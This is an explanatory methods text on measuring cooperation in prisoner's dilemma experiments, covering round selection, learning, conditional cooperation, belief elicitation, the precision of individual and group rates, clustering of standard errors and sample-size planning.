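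Cooper and colleagues counted the last ten of the 20 games for two reasons. They wanted to match the experience of the players in fixed pairs, who began with ten one-shot games. They also found that results were not independent across all 20 games, but saw no sign of dependence within the last ten. However, a test with 40 people could easily miss a slow decline, and they describe cooperation as generally still falling.

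### First rounds, all rounds and late rounds

| Rounds counted | What the rate measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First round | What people do before they have met any partner | Each player makes only one choice, so individual rates are 0% or 100% |
| All rounds | Average behavior over the session | The rate depends on the length of the session |
| Late rounds | What people do after seeing how others behave | The rate depends on which partners a player happened to meet |

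If the Iowa session had continued for ten more games at 22% cooperation, the rate for all games would have dropped from 30% to 27%, even though experienced players were behaving just as before. This makes it hard to compare experiments of different lengths by their rates for all games.

Ghidoni and colleagues regard the first round as the cleanest measure for comparing treatments, because no earlier partner can have influenced the choice. But first-round data can miss the effect of treatments that take time to work. In Duffy and Ochs's groups of 14, players with fixed partners cooperated only 5 percentage points more than players with random partners in the first round, but 36 points more over the first half of the session and 59 points more over the second.

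Repeated games further complicate the choice of rounds, because cooperation can fall within each supergame and still rise over the session. In the fixed pairs, cooperation was a little over 10 points lower at the end of a supergame than at its start, but each new supergame tended to begin at a higher level than the last.

### How inexperience hides the effect of repetition

In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced games with a random ending. Their participants played one repeated game against a computer program for each continuation probability. A higher continuation probability raised cooperation only modestly, and in 1995 Roth still called the evidence "equivocal".

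Dal Bó and Fréchette suspected that the participants had too little experience. They pooled 15 later experiments with 2,415 people, in which each person played at least seven supergames or one-shot games with the same payoffs and continuation probability. They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, for which g and l are both 0.5.

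| Continuation probability | Roth and Murnighan's result | Estimate, 1st supergame | Estimate, 7th supergame | Estimate, 15th supergame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 19% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 36% | 62% | 69% | 81% |
| Highest minus lowest | 17 points | 14 points | 39 points | 61 points |

The effect of repetition is about as small in the first supergame as it was in 1978, but more than four times as large by the fifteenth. Newcomers know the continuation probability but not how other people will respond to it, so they start out behaving much alike. Their behavior then diverges as they see how others play. People whose previous opponent had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to do the same, although they usually faced someone new. A small initial difference between two treatments can therefore grow with every supergame.

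Cooperation also depends on how long the previous supergame happened to last. With the same continuation probability, people were about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a supergame of 15 rounds than after one of 5. An experimenter can keep this from distorting a comparison by drawing the lengths in advance and using the same sequence in every treatment with that probability.

The estimates for the fifteenth supergame are less reliable than the others because many experiments ended earlier, leaving data on only 1,030 people. However, cooperation moved in the same directions from the start. Dal Bó and Fréchette used first rounds because supergames vary in length and later choices depend on earlier ones. They found a similar pattern for mutual cooperation in the last round, so the effect persists after the first round.

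Their equations also apply to one-shot games. With the Iowa payoffs and no chance of continuing, they predict cooperation rates of 46% in the first game, 24% in the seventh and 12% in the fifteenth. Actual cooperation also fell, but less steeply, from 38% to 22%.

Experience does not always reduce cooperation. In treatments where selfish players could not sustain cooperation, the first-round rate fell from 34% in the first supergame to 14% in the seventh. Where they could, it fell only from 51% to 49%.

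### Why cooperation declines with random partners

Cooperation might decline because the known last round is approaching, because players learn that defection pays more, or because conditional cooperators meet too many defectors.

Cooperation can fall even when players don't know which round will be the last, as it did among Duffy and Ochs's players with random partners. Their cooperation rate fell from 43% in the first round to an average of 4.5% over the second half of the session. In the experiment by Ghidoni and colleagues, everyone knew there would be ten rounds, and cooperation fell by about 4 percentage points a round. Players in the turnpike could never influence a later partner, so they had no more reason to defect in round 10 than in round 1. Their cooperation still fell, and the trend did not differ significantly from the trends in the random groups.

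When people keep the same partner, a known end has a much clearer effect. The Iowa pairs cooperated more than half the time through round 9, then only 23% of the time in round 10. Embrey and colleagues found that people in such games gradually learn to cooperate conditionally up to a certain round and defect from then on. Once they play this way, they start defecting earlier as they gain experience. But in games of ten rounds, average cooperation rose with experience, partly because players defected less often in the early rounds. An analyst who counted only the last few rounds could therefore conclude that these people were learning to defect, when counting all rounds would show cooperation rising.

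Learning that defection earns more probably explains some of the decline in cooperation with random partners. Gächter and colleagues showed participants no results until they had made all their choices, but cooperation still fell over the eight games, so the participants cannot have been reacting to their partners. Learning without feedback is sometimes called virtual learning, since people learn by thinking about the game again.

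However, thinking about the game may have made some of them more pessimistic about others, rather than more aware of their own dominant choice. Their expectations of other people's cooperation also fell over the eight games. Among the online workers, the fall in cooperation was no longer statistically significant once the analysis held these expectations constant.

Duffy and Ochs saw cooperation rise whenever a new supergame began, even with random partners. A player who has understood that defection always pays more in a one-shot game has no obvious reason to try cooperation again. The chance of another round was always 90%, so the expected number of remaining rounds was the same at the start of a supergame as in any later round. Some players may have hoped that everyone would treat the new supergame as a fresh start.

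Only a few people produced these restarts, and most gave up cooperating. In the four ordinary sessions with random partners, 22 of the 56 players cooperated in at least 10% of rounds during the first half, but only nine did in the second half, all in the same session. As players gave up, the rise in cooperation at the start of each supergame became smaller.

### How disappointed cooperators give up

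In three other sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked players before a one-shot game how many of the 13 others would have to cooperate for them to cooperate too. Among conditional cooperators, this threshold averaged eight. In each pair, the computer applied one player's threshold to the actual number of cooperators and used the other player's ordinary choice, so players had a reason to state the threshold they really wanted.

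Between 21% and 50% of the players in each session said they would never cooperate. Only one person in the three sessions was willing to cooperate regardless of what the others did.

Such thresholds can make cooperation collapse. Suppose that in a group of 14, five players never cooperate and the other nine have thresholds of 3, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, which average eight. All nine start by cooperating, and after each round everyone learns how many people cooperated.

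| Round | Players who cooperate | Other cooperators each of them sees | Who cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (64%) | 8 | Players with thresholds of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8 |
| 2 | 5 (36%) | 4 | The player with a threshold of 3 |
| 3 | 1 (7%) | 0 | Nobody |

The players with the highest thresholds stop cooperating first, which leaves too few cooperators for the players with the next-highest thresholds, so they stop too. Cooperation collapses even though nobody in this group has become more selfish or learned anything about the payoffs. In a real session, the collapse takes longer because players usually see only one partner's choice per round.

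The players in Duffy and Ochs's three sessions did learn how many people had cooperated in the one-shot game, and only 26% had. In the first round of the supergames with random partners that followed, 14% cooperated, compared with 43% in the ordinary sessions. We would expect this from people who need about eight cooperators among the 13 others before cooperating themselves, although being asked to state a rule might also have made them think harder about defecting.

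Duffy and Ochs asked players to forecast the number of cooperators before every round, then checked whether each player's threshold and forecast predicted the player's choice. For conditional cooperators, the prediction was right 84% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these players cooperated in only 6.5% of rounds, so predicting defection every time would have been right 93.5% of the time. In at least 9% of rounds, they defected even though their rule and forecast implied cooperation. Some may have been less willing to cooperate than they had said, or may have changed their minds after a few bad experiences.

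Players' reactions to individual partners provide better evidence. The next table, based on regressions by Ghidoni and colleagues, shows how much more likely players were to cooperate if an earlier partner had cooperated.

| | Groups of four | Groups of six | Turnpike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last partner cooperated | +21 points | +12 points | +13 points |
| Partner before that cooperated | +15 points | +12 points | +8 points |

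(The second row comes from a separate regression that includes both partners.)

The turnpike column is the most informative. In a small group, a partner may cooperate because of something the player did earlier, and the player may cooperate to influence someone they could meet again. Neither is possible in the turnpike, but players there still responded to their partners, most likely because they learned something from each choice about how cooperative the others were.

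These reactions to disappointing partners account for part of the decline in cooperation, perhaps a third to a half. The estimated fall is 4.0 points a round when the regression leaves out earlier partners' choices, 2.7 points when it includes the last partner's choice and 2.2 points when it includes the last two. The comparison is rough because the regressions that include earlier choices have to drop the first one or two rounds. Virtual learning could explain some of the remaining decline.

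Trial and error could produce a similar pattern. A cooperator earns R against another cooperator but only S against a defector, so someone who repeats choices that paid well would also stop cooperating after meeting a defector. An analyst can separate the two explanations by looking at players who defected in the previous round. If their partner cooperated, they earned T, the highest payoff in the table. A player learning by trial and error would then be more inclined to defect again, whereas a conditional cooperator should become more willing to cooperate.

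### Asking players what they expect

If cooperation falls because people become pessimistic, an experimenter should measure what they expect as well as what they do. Gächter and colleagues had participants choose A or B and, on the same screen, state from 0 to 100% how likely their partner was to choose A. The experimenters randomized the order of the two questions.

They did not pay for accurate answers. If both tasks were paid, a cautious person could cooperate and predict that the partner would defect, so that a correct prediction would make up for some of the loss. Duffy and Ochs did pay for accuracy, but in the supergames they paid for only one randomly chosen round, which makes this hedge less useful.

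| | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between expectation and cooperation | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Additional cooperation when the expectation is 10 points higher | 5.8 points | 4.3 points | 5.7 points |

The second row controls for payoffs and personal characteristics. People who expected more cooperation clearly cooperated more, as the theory of conditional cooperation predicts.

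Choices could also affect beliefs. Someone who has decided to cooperate may assume that others will too, and someone who has decided to defect may justify it by expecting the partner to defect. A common cause, such as a trusting personality, could also affect both choices and beliefs. The option labels affected both among the workers who played one game. Most of them expected their partner to choose A, whether A meant cooperation or defection, and they tended to choose A themselves. The regressions adjust for the labels but cannot adjust for unmeasured causes.

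The same problem affects estimates of how payoffs influence cooperation. Gächter and colleagues calculated that 37% of the effect of EFF on the students' cooperation was mediated by expectations, compared with 23% for workers who played eight games and 15% for those who played one. These shares are correct only if nothing unmeasured influences both expectations and choices, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

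To find out whether expectations cause cooperation, an experimenter has to change people's expectations. For example, one randomly chosen group could see the true cooperation rate from an earlier session where most people cooperated, and another group could see the rate from a session where few did. If the first group then cooperates more, personality cannot explain the difference. Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier, which found the same positive link between beliefs and cooperation, though in a related social dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma.

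### Withholding the results

Withholding all results until the end, as Gächter and colleagues did, makes individual cooperation rates easier to compare. When players see results as they play, some become discouraged just because they were unlucky in their partners. If each partner cooperates with probability 0.22, about 8% of players will meet no cooperators in ten games, while 16% will meet at least four. Two people with the same preferences and initial expectations could therefore end the session with quite different cooperation rates.

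The drawback is that the experiment measures inexperienced players. Its rates are closer to first-round rates than to late ones, and they may not last once people see how others behave. The Nottingham students cooperated 45% of the time in the game with payoffs of 600, 500, 200 and 20, which of the eight games is the most similar to the Iowa game in TEMPT, RISK and EFF. The Iowa students cooperated 22% of the time. Experience may explain much of this gap, because the Iowa students had already seen the results of at least ten games. In their first ten games, they cooperated 38% of the time.

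Withholding results also prevents the experimenter from studying restarts and reactions to partners, and it could hide a treatment effect that takes time to develop, such as the effect of repetition. Cooperation can still fall over the rounds, because subjects can learn from playing even without feedback (virtual learning). If the payoffs vary, the experimenter should therefore randomize the order of the games. Otherwise, the payoffs of a late game will seem less favorable to cooperation than they are.

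A compromise is to begin with practice games in which players see every result, then measure cooperation in a block of games without feedback. The players would have some experience, and their luck with partners in the measured games could not affect their choices. Their luck in the practice games still could, but a longer practice period would help to even it out.

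## Judging how precise a rate is and comparing treatments

Ten games are a small sample of a player's behavior. Even a player who ignores what earlier partners did and cooperates with probability 0.3 in every game will cooperate in exactly three of ten only 27% of the time. The rest of the time, the measured cooperation rate will be above or below 0.3.

### One player's rate

Suppose a player cooperated in two of ten games. The 95% Wilson interval contains every probability p for which the observed rate c is within 1.96 standard errors:

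|c − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With c = 0.2 and n = 10, the Wilson interval runs from about 6% to 51%. The simpler textbook formula, which uses c instead of p under the root, gives −5% to 45%, and for a player who never cooperated it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval for that player runs from 0% to 28%, so the 14 Iowa students who defected in all of their last ten games might still have cooperated occasionally in a longer session.

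| Games played | Cooperative choices | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% |
| 40 | 8 | 10% to 35% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |

This uncertainty makes it risky to sort players using a 50% cooperation cutoff, as Cooper and colleagues did. The next table shows how this cutoff would classify players after ten games, given their true probability of cooperating.

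| True probability | Below 50% | Exactly 50% | Above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 25% | 38% |

A player who cooperates with probability 0.4 should be below the line but ends up above it 17% of the time. More games reduce this error rate slowly, to 13% after 20 games and 6% after 50. Of the five Iowa students who counted as altruists in the last ten games, three had cooperated six times. The interval for six out of ten is 31% to 83%, so any of the three could easily belong below the line.

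### Separating chance from differences between people

The individual rates in the last ten Iowa games, which we worked out earlier from the reported types and mistakes, have a variance of 0.058. If all 40 students had cooperated with the same probability of 0.2225, chance alone would have produced a variance of about 0.2225 × 0.7775/10 = 0.017. We can use the difference between these variances to estimate how much the students differed.

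Let each student have a fixed probability of cooperating. Call the mean of these probabilities m and their variance V. The variance of the observed rates is V plus the average amount of chance variation:

Var(c) = V + (average of p(1 − p))/n.

The average of p² is m² + V, so the average of p(1 − p) is m(1 − m) − V. Substituting this and solving for V gives

V = (Var(c) − m(1 − m)/n)/(1 − 1/n) = (0.0582 − 0.0173)/0.9 ≈ 0.045.

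Differences between people therefore account for 0.045/0.058, or about 78% of the spread. Subtracting 0.017 from 0.058 would put this share at 70%, which is too low because people with probabilities near 0 or 1 vary less by chance than someone with an average probability.

The same 78% can be used to judge how far to trust an individual rate. The best simple estimate of a student's probability of cooperating moves the observed rate 22% of the way toward the group mean. The estimate is 52% for a student who cooperated in 60% of games and 5% for one who never cooperated.

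The estimate itself is imprecise with 40 students. Without the one student who always cooperated, it falls from 78% to 70%.

It also depends on each student having a constant probability of cooperating over the ten games, with each choice independent of the last. If everyone's probability was drifting down, chance contributed slightly less than the formula allows, and the share due to people is slightly too low. Runs of similar choices could cause a more serious error in the other direction. For example, a student who meets a defector may then stop cooperating for several games. Such runs spread the rates out, and the formula counts the extra spread as lasting differences between people, along with any effect of the partners a student happened to meet in the first ten games.

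An analyst with the raw data could check for drift or runs in a student's choices. If probabilities are constant, the student's choices in games 11 and 12 should be no more strongly correlated than those in games 11 and 20. A stronger correlation between neighboring games would suggest drift or runs.

### Do people treat every partner alike?

A fixed probability is a weaker assumption than a fixed rule, under which a player always makes the same choice in the same situation. *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option* (Hauk, 1999) tested the fixed-rule assumption with 70 students in Barcelona. The students played up to ten games of ten rounds each. In each game, a student played six others at the same time and could choose differently against each one. In some sessions, students could also refuse to play with someone.

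All but two of the students at some point treated opponents who had behaved identically differently from one another. Some cooperated with only a few partners at first, then with others once that had worked. Such unequal treatment became less common with experience, but 49 of the 70 students still showed it in the last three games.

A student needed only one instance to count, and the six opening moves in every game gave many opportunities. Trying out cooperation on a few partners also makes sense only if they will be there in the next round. Hauk's result is therefore strong evidence against fixed rules in repeated games, but weaker evidence about how much people vary between one-shot games.

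In the Iowa one-shot games, individual choices varied, but players' cooperation rates rarely crossed 50%. Of the 25 students who cooperated in less than half of their first ten games, only one cooperated in more than half of the last ten. A person's cooperation rate can thus be fairly stable even if their choice with the next partner is unpredictable.

### The precision of the group's rate

If we treat the Iowa students' last 400 choices as independent, the standard error of their 22.25% cooperation rate is √(0.2225 × 0.7775/400), or 2.1 percentage points. But ten choices by one student provide less information than one choice by each of ten students. If we instead treat each student's rate as a single observation, the standard error is the standard deviation of the rates, 0.241, divided by √40, or 3.8 points. The 95% interval then widens from 18–26% to 15–30%.

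To see what the repetition costs, let a be the correlation between two choices by the same player. It equals V/(m(1 − m)), which is 0.26 here. With n choices per player, the variance of the group's rate is larger than it would be with independent choices by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)a = 1 + 9 × 0.26 ≈ 3.4.

The 400 choices therefore carry about as much information as 120 independent ones. Cooper and colleagues found no dependence between these periods, but one student's ten choices may still be correlated.

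Adding students improves the estimate more than adding games. With the same differences between students, doubling the games to 20 each would reduce the standard error only from 3.8 to 3.6 points, while doubling the number of students would reduce it to 2.7. With 40 students, the standard error would not fall below 3.4 points however many games they played, because they are only a sample of the people the experimenter could have recruited.

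### Players who share partners

Treating each player as one observation still overstates precision if players see results as they go. When Anna defects against Ben and Ben then defects against Carl, the cooperation rates of all three fall together. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, gives the example of ten sessions, each with 12 people playing 20 rounds with random rematching. The sessions produce 2,400 choices (the slide has 2,800) but far fewer independent observations.

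Let b be the correlation between choices by two different players in the same matching group. In a group of k players, each choice has n − 1 companions by the same player and n(k − 1) by others, so the factor becomes

1 + (n − 1)a + n(k − 1)b.

Even a small b matters because so many pairs of choices share it. All 40 Iowa students played in a single rotation, so if b was 0.02, the standard error of their cooperation rate was about 6.9 points instead of 3.8. Estimating b requires comparing sessions, so it can't be done with only one.

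The turnpike does not remove this problem, because players can still imitate their partners or learn from them what people in the room are like (Fréchette, 2012, *Session-effects in the laboratory*).

Fréchette's most striking example comes from a different game, in which players chose a number from 1 to 7 and their payoffs depended on their own number and the group's median. In each of 12 sessions, the median stayed the same from the first round to the last. By round 10, all the players in 11 of the sessions were choosing it, so a hundred players in such a session would provide little more information than ten.

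The matching group is therefore the safe unit of analysis. Ghidoni and colleagues collected 2,180 choices from 218 players, but they clustered the standard errors in their regressions by matching group, which allows any pattern of correlation within each of the 33 groups. Eighteen groups had four players and 11 had six, so the other four groups must be the four turnpike sessions, each counted as one group.

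Clustering makes the estimates much less precise. Groups of four cooperated an estimated 11 points more than groups of six, and the reported p-value of 0.012 implies a standard error of about 4.4 points, compared with about 2.2 if all the choices had been independent. The comparison with the turnpike is less secure than its p-value of 0.057 suggests, because four sessions are very few for estimating how much turnpike sessions vary.

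Separate matching groups in the same room can still share an experimenter, a time of day or a noisy corridor. Splitting a session into smaller groups doesn't remove these influences, and only clustering by session allows for them. Alvin Roth and co-authors, who compared behavior in four countries, checked for the experimenter's influence by having each experimenter also run sessions in the United States, and found no differences between experimenters. Fréchette doubts that shared conditions often have large effects in a carefully run experiment, so clustering by matching group is usually reasonable if every session follows the same procedure.

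Another drawback of small groups is that their outcomes depend more on who happens to be in them. Fréchette simulated players who, much like conditional cooperators, choose option B only if they expect more than 60% of others to choose it. They base their expectations on their past partners' choices. In the first round, 40% chose B. By round 10, nobody chose B in a very large population and only 2% did in groups of 16, but 17% still did in groups of four.

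### Clustering by player or by session

Economists disagree about the level at which to cluster standard errors. Kim (2022), in *Clustering standard errors at the "session" level*, found 124 papers in one journal that mentioned clustered standard errors. Of these, 40 clustered by participant and 34 by session. Kim argues that clustering by participant is usually right when people make the same decision repeatedly with changing partners.

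The argument rests partly on simulations with eight sessions of 18 people and no real difference between treatments. A test at the 5% level should then find a significant difference 5% of the time. Clustering by session gave false positives about 10% of the time in every scenario. Clustering by participant gave them between 1.5% and 13% of the time, depending on how the simulated players reacted to each other.

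The highest figure is the relevant one for the prisoner's dilemma. It came from players who tended to repeat their own choices and also moved toward what their last group had done, as conditional cooperators do. Clustering by participant is therefore likely to make differences look too certain when players see results. Clustering by session had problems mainly because eight sessions are too few for the usual formula. An analyst can avoid most of these problems by averaging each session and comparing the averages with an ordinary t-test. With eight averages, this test requires a difference of 2.45 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

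With eight sessions of 16 people playing ten games each, if choices are independent, averaging them by session makes the smallest significant difference only about 1.25 times as large as when every choice counts separately. Fréchette calculates that it would be more than 15 times as large, but this assumes that session averages vary as much as single choices. Averages of independent choices vary much less than that, and they would vary as much only if everyone in a session always did the same thing.

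Some analysts prefer a test that uses only the ranking of the session averages. With three sessions per treatment, the exact version of this test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference. With four per treatment, the minimum is about 0.03.

Experimenters sometimes run sessions in matched pairs, with one session of each treatment at the same time of day. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2024) show in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* that if the regression includes a separate constant for each pair, the analyst should cluster standard errors by pair. If the analyst clusters by session instead, a test at the 5% level can find an effect where there is none up to 16.5% of the time.

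Gächter and colleagues clustered by participant, which is appropriate for their design because players who see no results cannot influence each other.

### How many players a comparison needs

Suppose an experimenter expects one treatment to produce a cooperation rate of 20% and another 30%. The experimenter wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the expected difference is real. If each person makes one independent choice, the number of people needed in each treatment is about

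N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²
= 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01 ≈ 290.

The sample size formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting smaller effects requires much larger samples. Distinguishing 20% from 25% would take about 1,090 people per treatment.

Many experimenters recruit far fewer people by convention. List, Sadoff and Wagner (2011) observe that most studies put at least 30 people in each treatment, in a passage from a working-paper version of *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* quoted by the economist Chris Blattman. With 30 people per treatment making one choice each, an experiment has 80% power only if the cooperation rates differ by about 35 percentage points.

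Having each person play several games reduces the number of people needed, but clustering makes the reduction smaller. The next table assumes ten games per person, matching groups of ten and the Iowa value of a = 0.26. To get the number of players, we multiply the 290 independent choices by the factor for clustering and divide by ten.

| Correlation between different players (b) | Factor | Choices per treatment | Players per treatment |
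|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 980 | 98 |
| 0.02 | 5.2 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 7.9 | 2,280 | 228 |

The experimenter has to guess b in advance, preferably from earlier data. The standard errors that Ghidoni and colleagues report would fit a b of roughly 0.02 if their players differed from one another as much as the Iowa students did. J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials, says that dividing participants equally between treatments usually gives the most statistical power.

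The expected difference is another guess, and an optimistic one can leave an experiment too small. For their study with one game per person, Gächter and colleagues planned to detect a difference between cooperation rates of 40% and 60%, the largest effect in their first study. (Their footnote switches the two rates. The games with less temptation had the higher one.) They calculated that 95% power would require 160 people per game and aimed for 200. But the largest of several observed differences is usually partly due to luck. An experiment with 200 people per game would miss a true difference of 10 percentage points between two games about half the time.

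Combining all eight games in one regression made up for this. The 95% interval for the effect of moving from low to high temptation runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of 4, so the 20-point fall they had planned for is very unlikely.

The matching protocol also affects how many people an experiment needs. A turnpike of ten rounds needs 20 people per session. With b at 0.02, an experimenter would need about 210 people per treatment, in 10 or 11 sessions, to detect the difference between cooperation rates of 20% and 30%. Withholding the results should bring b close to zero and reduce the number of people needed per treatment to about 100.
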